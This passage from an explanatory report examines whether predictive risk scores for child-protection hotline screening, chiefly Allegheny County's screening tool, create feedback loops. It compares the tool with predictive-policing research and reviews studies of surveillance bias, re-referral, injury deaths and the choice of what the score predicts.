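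The cutoff also means that a temporary increase in reporting can raise the rate permanently. Suppose a new school counselor in West reports freely for a year, pushing the rate up to 0.30, and then leaves. If g were 0.05 at every rate, West would be back to about 0.21 within two years. But West is now above the cutoff, so the next year's rate is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35, and it keeps rising toward 0.40 even though the children are in no more danger than before. A higher rate would be less persistent for individual families, because their yearly counts are small whole numbers and a family that goes 18 months without a call has no referrals left in any of the AFST's time-limited counts.

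Samant and colleagues warn of a feedback loop that "quickly magnifies" the biases in the system. In this model, the gap widens much only if g is large, and the ratio widens only if g differs between groups. In their survey, they don't estimate g or how it differs between groups. But a gap can do harm even if it doesn't widen. If East's base is higher because its families are watched more closely, and not because children there are in more danger, those families will face extra investigations every year even if g is zero.

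### What research on policing found

Much of the theory behind the feedback argument comes from work on predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police patrol accordingly. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates based on a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, on the police records for every day of 2011. If police had followed its forecasts, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

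In that result, the software only passed on a gap already in the records, without any feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the software sent them, and they added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The forecasts for the targeted areas then rose further and further above those for other areas. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the simulation shows what follows if extra patrols find extra crime, but it isn't evidence that they do.

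*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a process with an urn of red and black balls, one color for each of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of that color, which makes a return visit more likely. When the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and luck, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10 and 11 percent, all the patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate.

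In that version, the only data are *discovered* incidents, which police record because they were present. Ensign and colleagues then added *reported* incidents, which residents phone in regardless of where police are patrolling. Their formula gives the following long-run shares of patrols for the area with more crime, assuming both kinds of incident reflect true crime rates.

| Weight on discovered incidents | Crime rates of 10% and 11% | Crime rates of 10% and 20% |
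|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| 6% | 52.5% | 67.1% |
| 0% (the correct shares) | 52.4% | 66.7% |

Reported incidents greatly weaken the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues stress that they don't remove the error entirely, but even at equal weights they reduce the runaway to a moderate bias. The table includes a 6 percent row because *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) puts the share of crime reports that come from police at the scene at about 6 percent, against about 80 percent from victims and witnesses. At that weight the loop nearly vanishes. Real software may behave worse than the urn, however. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol with both kinds of incident, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback. Their remedy is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often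 police visit. If 90 percent of patrols go to one area, the police drop 90 percent of what they discover there, and the forecasts then settle near the true rates.

PredPol objected to the Oakland study, saying that its own software uses neither arrests nor drug offenses. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by a group that analyzes human-rights data, Lum replied that the Oakland records included crime reports that had not led to an arrest, and that residents' reports can be skewed too. Akpinar and colleagues tested that second point. They took victimization and reporting rates from a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, generated artificial crimes, removed the ones that victims would not have reported, and forecast hot spots from the rest. Some forecast hot spots moved from high-crime districts where few victims report to districts where more do. The simulation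 included no patrols, and therefore no feedback loop, so differences in reporting rates were enough to move the hot spots.

Developers also object that patrols are supposed to deter crime, which would weaken the loop or reverse it. Akpinar and colleagues cite mixed evidence. In a Pittsburgh trial, serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in chronic ones, and about 20,000 patrols led to four arrests, so there was little new arrest data to feed back. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction. In child protection, an investigation that gets a mother into treatment could likewise lower next year's reports, and g would be negative if that effect were strong enough.

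More realistic simulations give more mixed results than the urn. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of PredPol in eight settings, and compared it with ordinary hot-spot policing, which maps where recent crime has been densest. Under PredPol, patrols became less evenly spread across neighborhoods in all eight settings, and the racial gap in patrols relative to crime grew in six. The trend was mostly toward white neighborhoods when the data included all types of crime, but PredPol moved toward Black neighborhoods when the data included only aggravated assaults. Ordinary hot-spot policing had similar problems, which supports the point that a feedback loop can arise without sophisticated software.

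The Baltimore simulation assumed that officers discover much of the crime themselves. One officer in a neighborhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, and two had a 75 percent chance, while the public reported at most 40 percent of crimes. The simulation also left out any effect of patrols on crime. A field experiment that Semsar and colleagues review compared days when an algorithm chose the hot spots with days when an analyst did, and found no evidence of racial bias in arrests. But it didn't track the concentration of patrols over the long run, where a feedback loop would appear.

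### How much of this applies to a hotline

Child-protection referrals resemble reported incidents much more than discovered ones. Teachers, doctors, police officers and relatives make the calls, and most would see the child whether or not the agency had ever visited. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services once defended its re-referral model on these grounds, writing that re-referral is independent of the child-welfare system "because referrals come from the community". If that were strictly true, the urn results would suggest that a hotline faces little risk of a runaway loop.

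A repeat referral can result from an earlier investigation even when the caller doesn't work for the agency. A teacher who has taught a girl since September is an outside source, because the teacher would have known her without any investigation. A parenting instructor who met the family because a caseworker sent them is closer to a patrol officer, who sees crime where the department sends patrols, even though the instructor works for a charity. An agency that wants to know how many of its repeat referrals arise this way should count those made by people who met the family through an earlier case. The usual division into professional and non-professional reporters doesn't identify them.

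Many of the model's inputs are also discovered in the strict sense, because the agency can record them only after it has acted. Of the 31 history variables in version 2 of the AFST, 16 record founded allegations, opened cases and placements. The other 15 depend on referrals or allegations. These counts don't show each group's combined weight in the model, so they can't be used directly in the urn formula. But a buyer who is told that the data "come from the community" has reason to ask about the 16 variables that depend on the agency's actions.

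Other differences make a hotline more stable than the urn. The urn has one patrol, which collects no data from one area while it is in the other. At a hotline, investigating one family doesn't stop anyone from calling about another, and a referral that the agency screens out still goes on file. In the simulation by Ensign and colleagues, PredPol retrained every day on the previous 180 days of incidents, so each day's patrols affected the next day's forecast. The AFST's inputs change with each call, but its weights stay fixed between versions. Any feedback that works through retraining would therefore take years to develop, and an agency could miss it in a short evaluation.

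The urn model's assumption that reports reflect true rates is the one that applies least well to a hotline. It fails for the Adamses and the Bakers, and it failed in the districts of Bogotá. For hotlines, this research therefore supports concern about a lasting gap caused by unequal reporting more than concern about a runaway feedback loop. A runaway loop is less likely unless the agency creates much of its own data or a cutoff gives some groups much stronger feedback than others.

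The comparison with policing is closest for tools that score places. Samant and colleagues describe one from the company Predict-Align-Prevent, which uses the locations of past maltreatment to estimate where children are at greatest risk. The company's ethical review warned that the tool might increase surveillance of neighborhoods and so produce self-reinforcing data.

*A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System* (Du, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) used federal foster-care records through 2017 to forecast how many children would be in care in New York each month of fiscal 2018. The forecasts tracked the actual numbers closely, with a correlation of 0.98. When a simplified version of the AFST replaced human screeners in the simulation, the number of children in care rose in every variation tested.

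They also simulated biased reporting by adding extra reports about Black children who, if removed, would have had only short stays in care. This put more children in care and widened the racial gap. This happened because the software wrongly screens in some fraction of reports, so a group with more needless reports gets more needless investigations. In the terms used earlier, a higher m leads to more investigations even though h hasn't changed.

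The increase in the number of children in care is harder to apply to a real agency. The simulated software made every screening decision, while real screeners and supervisors can overrule a score. Du and colleagues trained the software on a balanced sample, even though most reported children never enter care, and they didn't adjust the cutoff for screening in. Both choices would tend to raise the number of children screened in. They also assumed that investigators would confirm the same share of cases no matter how many the software sent them, which is doubtful if the additional cases are weaker.

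The simulation doesn't test the loop, because it covers a single year in which no family's record grows and nobody retrains the model. A proper test would run for several years, add the results of each investigation to the family's file, let new contacts make new reports, and refit the model on the updated records. It would also need a realistic value for g, which has to come from following real families after the agency investigates them.

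## Testing whether repeated referrals mark danger or attention

The studies described here followed large numbers of real families after a first report. They looked for signs of surveillance bias, meaning extra reports that arise because people watch a family more closely, not because its children are in more danger. The studies don't estimate g directly, and some of the signs are weak evidence for or against this bias.

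### Who makes the later reports

When a caseworker sends a mother to a parenting class and someone there later reports her, that person probably works in mental health or social services. Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim (2017), in *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment*, reasoned that if this happened often, such staff would make a large share of later reports. They took federal records of 825,763 children in 44 states who were first reported before age seven, excluded those who entered foster care as a result, and followed the rest for three years. Just under 32 percent had a re-referral that the agency screened in.

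The study estimated the bias from a smaller sample, the 35 states that also recorded services. The sample included 162,443 children whose families received services after the first report and 505,191 whose families did not. Among the re-referred children, the study counted those whose re-referrals all came from mental-health or social-service staff. It left out children whom someone else, such as a neighbor, had also reported, because the agency would have heard about them anyway.

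At three months, 16.22 percent of the re-referred children in served families met that description, compared with 12.42 percent in unserved families. Drake and colleagues assumed that the two shares would have been equal without extra watching. Out of every 100 re-referred children in served families, 83.78 had a re-referral from someone else. If those children had made up 87.58 percent of the total, as they did in unserved families, the total would have been 95.66 instead of 100. The increase is therefore

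(1 − 0.1242) / (1 − 0.1622) − 1 = 0.0454

or 4.54 percent. By three years the shares had fallen to 9.04 and 7.37 percent, and the same formula gives 1.84 percent. That is about 7 extra re-referred children for every 1,000 in served families, which would make g very small.

The data also limit how large this bias could be. Even if every child in the 9.04 percent was re-referred only because of surveillance, surveillance would have increased re-referrals by just under 10 percent. An earlier review had suggested that evaluators of home-visiting programs assume a 50 percent increase, which would require a third of re-referrals to come only from such staff. Drake and colleagues traced that figure to two small trials. In one, five of 67 visited children had a report. Three of those reports came from the home visitor's concerns, and the reviewers calculated a bias of 150 percent by comparing those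 three with the other two.

A 2006 study by Chaffin and Bard, summarized by Drake and colleagues, reached a similar result using reports from program staff. Over three years, 27 percent of 2,618 people in parenting and family-support programs had a new report. Excluding reports made only by the programs' own workers lowered this to 26 percent. In a statewide nurse-visiting program with 9,514 participants, surveillance accounted for at most 6 percent of reports.

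These estimates count children, whereas several of the AFST's history variables count referrals. At three years, 22 percent of the re-referred children in served families had at least one re-referral from mental-health or social-service staff, but only 9 percent were re-referred by such staff alone. For the other 13 percent, Drake and colleagues disregard the staff's reports because someone else also reported the child, but a model that counts referrals includes them. The published figure is therefore a reasonable guide for a yes-or-no flag, but probably too low for a variable that counts referrals.

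The method also cannot detect surveillance that leaves the mix of callers unchanged. Served families had more re-referrals overall, 37.55 percent against 29.81 percent. Drake and colleagues attribute this to agencies offering services to families at higher risk, which is probably most of the explanation. But if a caseworker's visit to a school also made teachers and relatives more alert, every type of report could rise together and the shares would stay the same. The comparison group had also been through an agency response, so any surveillance that results from the investigation itself is present in both groups. About one caller in five had no classified source, and Drake and colleagues counted these callers as non-professional.

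Their regional data suggest a somewhat larger effect. They followed 7,185 children from a Midwestern metropolitan area through most of childhood and describe the effects as similar to the national ones or weaker. But applying their national formula to the regional data gives an increase of 5.7 percent for families on income assistance who received case management, compared with families whose first allegation was unfounded and who received no services. For families not on income assistance, the increase is 13.6 percent, although that figure is based on only 22 children. Social-service and mental-health staff also made about twice as large a share of the *first* reports on served families as on unserved ones, so some served families were probably in contact with a therapist before the agency got involved.

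*Estimating Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment Reporting During Home Visiting Program Involvement* (Holland, Esserman and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect. The study matched 4,015 families in Connecticut's home-visiting program with 15,870 similar families, and measured how investigated reports changed from the last six months of the program to the six months after it. The drop relative to the matched families implied that surveillance had produced 25.6 percent of the reports. On Drake and colleagues' scale, this is a 34 percent increase (0.256 / 0.744).

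| Study | Families | What the study treats as surveillance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and colleagues, national | Received services | Children re-referred only by mental-health or social-service staff | 4.5% at 3 months; 1.8% at 3 years |
| Drake and colleagues, regional, same formula | Case management, on income assistance | The same | 5.7% |
| Drake and colleagues, regional, same formula | Case management, not on income assistance | The same | 13.6% |
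| Chaffin and Bard | Family programs and nurse visits | Reports from program staff alone | About 6% at most |
| Holland and colleagues | Home visits, mostly to families with very young children | Drop in reports from all sources after the program | 34% |

Part of the difference comes from who is counted as the source of a report. Holland and colleagues read the case files of 194 visited families and found that home visitors had made only 10 percent of the reports. If their larger estimate is right, most of the extra reports came from other people, such as staff at a clinic where a visitor had sent the family. Another possible explanation is that a mother may leave the program because of a report, which would concentrate reports in her last six months there even if no one was watching the family more closely. These families had also joined a program for parents of young children, and most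 of what such a program involves doesn't follow an investigation that closes in a month.

Close contact can reduce reporting as well as increase it. *The Effect of VoorZorg, the Dutch Nurse-Family Partnership, on Child Maltreatment*, a randomized trial of nurse visits, describes professionals who report less because they are already working on the problem or don't want to damage their relationship with the mother. The report cites research in which the two effects nearly canceled out. For families that an agency has investigated, the evidence suggests that the effect on reporting is more likely to be several percent than 50 percent. The size of the effect is less certain for families with infants and weekly visitors.

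### Whether several reporters are better evidence than one

A child might also have many referrals because one hostile neighbor keeps reporting the family. *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact* tested this with 43,419 children born in California in 2000 whose first investigation concerned neglect alone. By age 18, 64 percent had been referred again. Among re-referred children whose first referral had a known source, 94 percent were later referred by a different type of reporter, such as a teacher after a doctor. The study treats this as a sign of real risk, because records are confidential and a teacher can't react to a referral they have never seen.

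The 94 percent figure doesn't show whether the families were dangerous or merely visible, because we would expect a figure in the nineties either way. Police made 20 percent of the first reports, medical staff 16 percent, other professionals 16 percent, and schools or daycare centers 14 percent. If later callers came at random from the same mix, a single re-referral would come from a different type of source 77 to 89 percent of the time, depending on how the remaining third of callers divides. The re-referred children had a median of three re-referrals, and with three random callers the chance of at least one different type is above 98 percent. The figure does make a lone persistent caller an unlikely explanation for most files, at least for the two-thirds of re-referred children with known sources, though anonymous callers may be among the rest.

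Confidential records don't make reporters fully independent either. Investigators often interview a child's teacher or doctor, who then knows about the case, and parents sometimes tell people themselves. Even reporters who know nothing about each other can make the same mistake.

Suppose 10 percent of the children in a group are in danger, and a teacher and a doctor each report 30 percent of the endangered children and 10 percent of the others. A report from one of them raises the chance that a child is in danger to 25 percent. If they judge independently, reports from both raise it to 50 percent. But suppose their mistaken reports all concern the 40 percent of safe children whose families look poor or disorganized, and each independently reports a quarter of those children. Reports from both then raise the chance to only about 29 percent, so the second report adds little even though it comes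 from a different profession.

The later allegations in the same California study provide stronger evidence. More than half of the re-referred children had a later allegation of physical or sexual abuse, although the first investigation had concerned only neglect. This is hard to explain as callers repeating an old complaint about neglect. However, many of these allegations never led to a finding.

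### Attention that begins before the first report

All these tests start with a family's first report, so they miss differences in how closely people watched the family before it. In the regional data from Drake and colleagues, among children whose first allegation was unfounded and whose families received no services, 71 percent of those on income assistance were referred again, compared with 39 percent of the others. This is one of the largest gaps in the study, and comparing reporter types can't explain it. Poor families may face more danger, or they may deal with more people who report, and either condition would usually exist before the first call.

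Schools provide better evidence because researchers can observe the same child before and after a change of school. In *Institutional Variation in Child Maltreatment Reporting*, Baron, Baum and colleagues (2026) linked Michigan school records to child-protection reports from 2017 to 2024. In some elementary schools almost no students had a report between kindergarten and fifth grade, while in others more than half did. The researchers estimated each school's tendency to report, after accounting for differences in students' risk, and checked the estimates against what happened when students changed schools. The schools' own practices explained about 40 percent of the variation between schools.

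Two equally endangered children can therefore have files of different lengths if they attend different schools. But differences in skill at recognizing high-risk cases explained more than twice as much of the variation in practices as differences in willingness to report. The schools that reported more also tended to be more skilled, so the additional reports weren't mostly noise. In simulations, policies that reduced or equalized reporting rates generally left more high-risk cases unreported. In *Beyond Reading, Writing, and Arithmetic*, Fitzpatrick, Benson and Bondurant (2020) used school-entry laws and school calendars to compare children with more and less time in school, and also found that the extra time exposed maltreatment that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

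In the Adams and Baker example, a skilled school raises p, the chance that someone reports real harm. A model builder who treated all reports from high-reporting schools as inflated would discard some of the best ones. The more serious error may be to assume that a child with no prior referrals is safe when the child's school rarely reports, because the lack of referrals is then weak evidence of safety.

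### Whether earlier reports predict deaths

Deaths avoid much of the problem because they enter the public record whether or not anyone was watching the family. *Report of Maltreatment as a Risk Factor for Injury Death* (Putnam-Hornstein, 2011) linked child-protection, birth and death records for more than 4.3 million children born in California from 1999 to 2006. A Child Welfare Monitor blog post on the study, *Report of Maltreatment*, gives the main results for the first five years of life. After adjustment for socioeconomic and other risk factors at birth, children with an earlier report died of intentional injuries at 5.9 times the rate of children with none. The ratio was 2 for unintentional injuries and 2.5 for all injuries. An earlier report was the strongest independent risk factor in the study.

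Putnam-Hornstein later helped build the AFST, but the result doesn't depend on trusting the tool. A coroner who knows of an earlier report might be more likely to call a death intentional. That could inflate the 5.9 ratio but not the 2.5 ratio, which includes every injury death regardless of classification. If reports reflected only attention, children with and without earlier reports should have died at about the same rate. Any investigation that protected a reported child would have lowered the ratio, so the danger at the time of the report may have been greater than the figures suggest.

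The study compares children who had a report with children who had none. It doesn't establish that a sixth referral adds as much information as the first, although a count gives them equal weight. A ratio of 2.5 is also compatible with many mistaken reports, since the group's average risk can be well above normal even if most of its families pose no unusual danger.

### Founded, unfounded and never investigated

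Most of the evidence suggests that unsubstantiated allegations also help predict harm, so an agency that tried to solve the problem by counting only substantiated ones would probably lose useful information. Youth Today (2011), a news outlet that covered Putnam-Hornstein's research, reported that an allegation was a risk factor for death whether or not an investigator had substantiated it.

Later agency contact follows the same pattern. In *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact*, 80 percent of infants with an unfounded first allegation were re-referred by age 18, compared with 83 percent of those who had a founded one and stayed at home. The gap was wider for later removal, at 29 percent and 43 percent. In the regional data from Drake and colleagues, the re-referral rate among children on income assistance whose families received no services was 71 percent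 after an unfounded first allegation and 61 percent after a founded one. Whether the first allegation was founded therefore does little to predict another referral. It may better predict serious danger, though the agency itself decides which children to remove.

The small difference between 80 and 83 percent is also weak evidence against surveillance bias. Founded cases lead to services more often, so if service providers made many reports, the founded group's rate should have been higher by a wider margin. But services that reduced harm could hide this effect.

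Screened-out referrals are useful here because they led to no caseworker visit or program referral. Cepuran, Heaton and Harison (2026), in *Trends and Re-Referral Trajectories Among Screened-out Children*, studied 42,330 children in one state whose first screened-out referral came between 2021 and 2023. Re-referral was most common when the first call came from a relative other than a parent, followed by calls from parents, and least common after calls from friends, neighbors and daycare providers. A grandmother who calls again may be seeing continued neglect or pursuing a family dispute, and the agency can't tell which from the number of referrals. The chance of re-referral also varied considerably between counties, even though none of these children had received an agency response to the first call.

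Using California investigations from 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children with a first founded allegation had an earlier referral that the agency had not investigated. This is a good reason to keep such referrals on file. But a screener can't infer from it how often an uninvestigated referral is followed by a founded allegation, because the calculation starts with confirmed victims and leaves out every child whose referral was never followed by one.

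### Comparing official records with what families say

The main study on the other side, which Drake and colleagues describe in detail, is by Widom and colleagues (2015). It followed adults whom a court had found to be maltreated as children and matched adults with no such history. Those with a history had 2.53 times the odds of an official report for maltreating their own children. The differences were smaller when the parents themselves were asked, with 1.83 times the odds of neglect and no excess of other maltreatment. The two groups' grown children also differed in their official records, but their own accounts did not show a similar difference. Widom and colleagues inferred that agencies detect more maltreatment in families with a history because someone is looking for it.

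That inference depends on how honestly and accurately people answer. A parent who spent part of childhood under agency supervision has good reason not to admit to hitting a child, and if such parents conceal more than others do, self-reports will understate the difference. Drake and colleagues mention poor recall as another explanation. They also object that the agency doesn't make reports to itself, so Widom and colleagues need to explain how a childhood case would lead someone else to call 20 years later.

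Drake and colleagues looked for surveillance across generations among 781 young mothers in their regional data. About 10 percent of the mothers with no childhood record were reported for maltreating their own children, compared with 23 percent of those who had received services and gave birth as minors or while in foster care. Professionals didn't make a larger share of the reports about mothers with a history, so Drake and colleagues found no evidence of such surveillance.

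Their own figures are less clear than that. They argue elsewhere that surveillance should show up in reports involving mental-health and social-service staff, not professionals in general. Those staff were involved in reports about roughly 18 of the 67 reported mothers who had received services as children, but only 5 of the 52 who had not. The surveillance explanation predicts this pattern, although the sample is small and some of the mothers were still in foster care and surrounded by social workers.

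Between 69 and 91 percent of the mothers with a report, depending on the group, had been in contact with some other public system during or after pregnancy. Drake and colleagues say this dilutes any effect of the childhood case. It also means that many people could have reported these mothers for reasons unrelated to that case. In version 2 of the AFST, the time-limited variables rarely reach back to a parent's childhood. But the flag for an alleged perpetrator's earlier referrals has no time limit, so a buyer should ask whether it includes referrals from when the adult was a child.

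### What an investigation changes

Comparing investigated families with other families is usually misleading because agencies investigate the more worrying ones. The AFST's cutoff allows a better comparison, since a family that scores just high enough for an investigation to be the default should be much like a family just below that point. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, used this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design. They found fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after referrals just above the cutoff than after those just below it. The effects were similar across children's sex, race and age.

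An opinion article from Independent Women (2025), an advocacy group that favors more investigations, reports that children above the threshold were 33 percent less likely to have an injury-related Medicaid claim within 60 days, and had 28 percent more wellness visits and 30 percent more immunizations. The article doesn't make clear whether the 33 percent compares everyone on the two sides of the threshold or only families whose investigation depended on the default. The distinction matters because staff don't always follow the default, and some families below the threshold are investigated anyway. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that, between December 2016 and November 2018, staff screened in 61 percent of the referrals flagged for automatic screen-in.

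A fall in claims might mean that frightened parents were avoiding doctors. The increase in wellness visits is evidence against general avoidance, though a parent could keep a vaccination appointment and still hide a bruise. It would help to check whether serious injuries also fell. *A Mixed Methods Evaluation of Early Childhood Abuse Prevention* points out, in discussing home-visiting programs, that families have less choice about seeking care for a fracture than for a minor injury, so an observer's presence has less effect on whether they seek it.

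If the result is right, the investigation reduced harm but also brought the child into contact with more people who must report suspicions. The first change lowers the referral count and the second raises it. In the earlier example, the Adams children suffered 0.2 harmful incidents a year, each with a 0.5 chance of being reported, and there were 0.05 mistaken reports a year, for an expected 0.15 referrals. Suppose an investigation cuts the harm by a third and more frequent doctor's visits raise the chance of a report to 0.7. The expected number of referrals becomes 0.133 × 0.7 + 0.05, or about 0.14, which is almost unchanged even though the children suffer a third less harm.

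Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey also found that investigations made it more likely that a parent would go to jail, which they interpret as a sign that investigators uncover crime in the home. Jail records are inputs to the AFST, so an investigation can raise a family's next score through a variable that isn't among the 31 history variables. An auditor who removes only those 31 will miss this effect. The arrest may be real information about danger, but the county might not have had the same information about a similar family one point below the cutoff. Analysis of the mechanisms suggests that the investigation itself improved children's health, rather than the jailing of parents or the removal of children.

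Their headline results don't include re-referral, the outcome that matters most for the loop. A before-and-after evaluation by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) partly addresses this. After the county adopted the LASSO version of the tool, along with other changes in policy and practice, families with a screened-in General Protective Services referral became less likely to have another referral within 180 days. The likelihood did not fall significantly after child-abuse referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score, so the tool may have contributed to the decline. But the risk of a later referral that the county *screened in* rose by nearly the same amount after both kinds, which suggests some broader change in screening. A family could therefore have fewer calls on file and more investigations.

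A randomized trial gives cleaner evidence on the effect of showing staff a risk score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors received a score for some referrals in addition to the usual records. Access to the score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and it reduced later referrals. A strong feedback loop through new reports would have increased them. However, neighbors are less likely to report a child who has moved to foster care, so fewer referrals need not mean that the families left together had become safer. The trial also doesn't rule out a loop through the agency's own records, because the extra placements and services are recorded even if no one makes another referral.

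Grimon (2026), in *Effects of the Child Protection System on Parents*, compared mothers whose investigators differed in how readily they intervened. Intervention increased mothers' enrollment in mental-health and substance-abuse treatment for a year, even when no one required it, and in borderline cases it could lead to years of involvement with social services. Treatment puts mothers in contact with new potential reporters during that year, which fits the early rise and later decline that Drake and colleagues found. It may also lead to behavioral-health diagnoses, which version 3 of the AFST uses. A mother who accepts help could then score higher than an equally troubled mother who never got any.

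### When the agency assesses without investigating

Many states now send lower-risk reports to an alternative response track instead of investigating them. Later reports on these families should fall if investigations were generating many of them, and rise if investigations were preventing a great deal of harm.

*Reforming Child Protection Services* (Keo, 2023) used federal records from 2004 to 2019 to compare states before and after they adopted the two-track system with states that had not adopted it. The policy didn't increase the chance of a re-referral within three years. In the more detailed estimates, the chance was 2 to 3 percentage points lower, with the largest fall among Black children, although the effect was not statistically significant for any single type of allegation. The records contain only re-referrals that received an agency response, so a state that began screening out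 more reports at the same time would also show a fall in re-referrals.

Keo cites an earlier study of six states in which greater use of alternative response was associated with fewer *founded* re-referrals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the alternative track can't produce a founded allegation. Assigning more families to it therefore lowers the number of founded re-referrals even if children are no safer.

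Alternative response doesn't remove the agency's attention either, since a worker still meets the family and may connect it with therapists and parenting classes. Keo's result suggests that many lower-risk families can go without a formal investigation and not be re-referred more often as a result. But it can't separate the benefit of a less threatening visit from the effect of being watched less. Separating them would require a third group of similar families whom the agency left alone, tracked with a measure of harm that doesn't depend on hotline calls.

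## Choosing what the score predicts and checking it against injuries

The developers of a risk model also need a measure of harm, because they fit the model to records of what happened to earlier children. Ideally, those children would have had no investigations or services after the first call, so that any later injury reflected only the danger at home. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of documents about the AFST, explains that no such records exist. The county had investigated about half of the children, and its actions affected what happened to them next. The AFST's developers therefore had to choose a recorded event to stand in for harm.

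### Four possible outcomes

The re-referral and placement rates below cover two years and come from Allegheny County referrals made between 2010 and 2014, before the county had the tool.

| Outcome | Who creates the record | How common it is | Overlap with the history variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-referral | Anyone who calls the hotline | 53% of screened-out children, 45% of screened-in children | Almost complete, since past and future calls are the same kind of event |
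| Founded allegation | The agency's investigator | About 16% of children who received a response nationally in 2024 | High, since it takes a call and an investigation, and the investigator can read the file |
| Placement | The agency and a judge | 13% of screened-in children, 5% of screened-out children | Considerable, since it usually starts with a call and an investigation |
| Death or near-death from maltreatment | Medical staff and official reviewers | 21 children in almost five years, counting events more than 50 days after a call | Lowest, though someone still decides whether maltreatment was the cause |

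The outcomes with the most data overlap most with the family's history. Re-referral is easy to model because it happens to about half of the children, but a model can predict it well just by identifying families that people keep reporting. Deaths and near-deaths are closest to what the agency wants to prevent, but 21 cases are far too few to estimate dozens of weights. The developers ruled out founded allegations because "founded" is not very meaningfully defined for General Protective Services referrals, which make up most of the county's caseload. That left re-referral and placement, and version 1 predicted both.

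### Why Allegheny County dropped the re-referral model

Version 1 used two models. One estimated the chance of a re-referral if the agency screened the referral out, and the other estimated the chance of placement if the agency screened it in. Screeners saw whichever score was higher, so a family could get a high score just because people were likely to call about it again.

Allegheny County gave several reasons for keeping only the placement model in version 2. High re-referral scores could come from custody disputes. The initial referral was the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicted referrals would overrepresent Black children. Screening staff were less convinced that cases with high re-referral scores needed an investigation. And when the developers compared both scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral score added nothing to the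 placement score.

The hospital result is the best evidence of the four, because a score can identify children in danger even if staff dislike it. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a further problem with predicting re-referrals. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected maltreatment, and referrals rose. The re-referral model was trained on calls made under the old rules. Its AUC was 0.68 for referrals from 2014, whose follow-up period ran into the new rules, compared with 0.73 for all years. The placement model showed no similar drop.

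Custody disputes and racial differences may make referrals a poor outcome to predict, but version 2 still uses them as inputs. The usual defense is that developers accept the outcome as given, while the fitting procedure weights each input by how much it helps predict that outcome. If repeated calls from feuding parents rarely led to placement in past cases, the model should give those calls little weight. This argument is good, but it relies on placement being a fair measure of danger, because placement determines the weight of each input.

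### How independent placement is

The county has argued that placement is fairly independent of its own staff. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), a judge decides, and lawyers represent the parents, the children and the county. Chouldechova and colleagues add that hotline staff don't decide placements. If the model predicted founded allegations instead of placement, they say, workers might confirm allegations because the model had predicted them.

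These safeguards make it harder for one worker to fulfill the model's prediction. Placement still depends on the agency, because a judge sees only the families that the agency brings to court, usually after an investigation. The difference in placement rates, 13 percent for screened-in children and 5 percent for screened-out children, fits this account, but it would also arise if screeners were good at identifying the children in most danger.

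Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a thought experiment, the oracle test, in which they consider which objections to the AFST would remain if it predicted with certainty which children would enter foster care. Objections to its accuracy would disappear. The concern that placement matches serious maltreatment better for some racial groups than for others would remain, because a tool that predicted placement perfectly would reproduce any such disparity. The test helps a buyer identify problems that more data and better software can't solve.

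Allegheny County doesn't always keep this distinction clear. Its current web page introducing the tool to the public describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the version 2 report describes a model that predicts placement. A screener would be wrong to read a score of 20 as a better-than-even chance of harm.

### The children whose outcome nobody observes

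Version 2 has to score every referral before the screening decision, but the developers trained and tested it only on the 45,801 records of referrals the county screened in. They left out the other 36,410 records (44 percent) because of the selective labels problem: the county didn't investigate those referrals, so any placements that investigations might have led to are missing from the data.

The effect on the history variables can be surprising. Suppose 1,000 children with long histories and 1,000 with none are in equal danger. In each group, 200 of the calls sound alarming and 800 don't. If the agency investigated everyone, it would place 30 percent of the children with alarming calls and 5 percent of the others. But screeners investigate all the alarming calls and use history to decide which of the others to investigate.

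| | Long history | No history |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming calls investigated | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Other calls investigated | 600 of 800 | 200 of 800 |
| Placements | 90 | 70 |
| Placement rate among investigated children | 11.25% | 17.5% |
| Placement rate if the agency investigated everyone | 10% | 10% |

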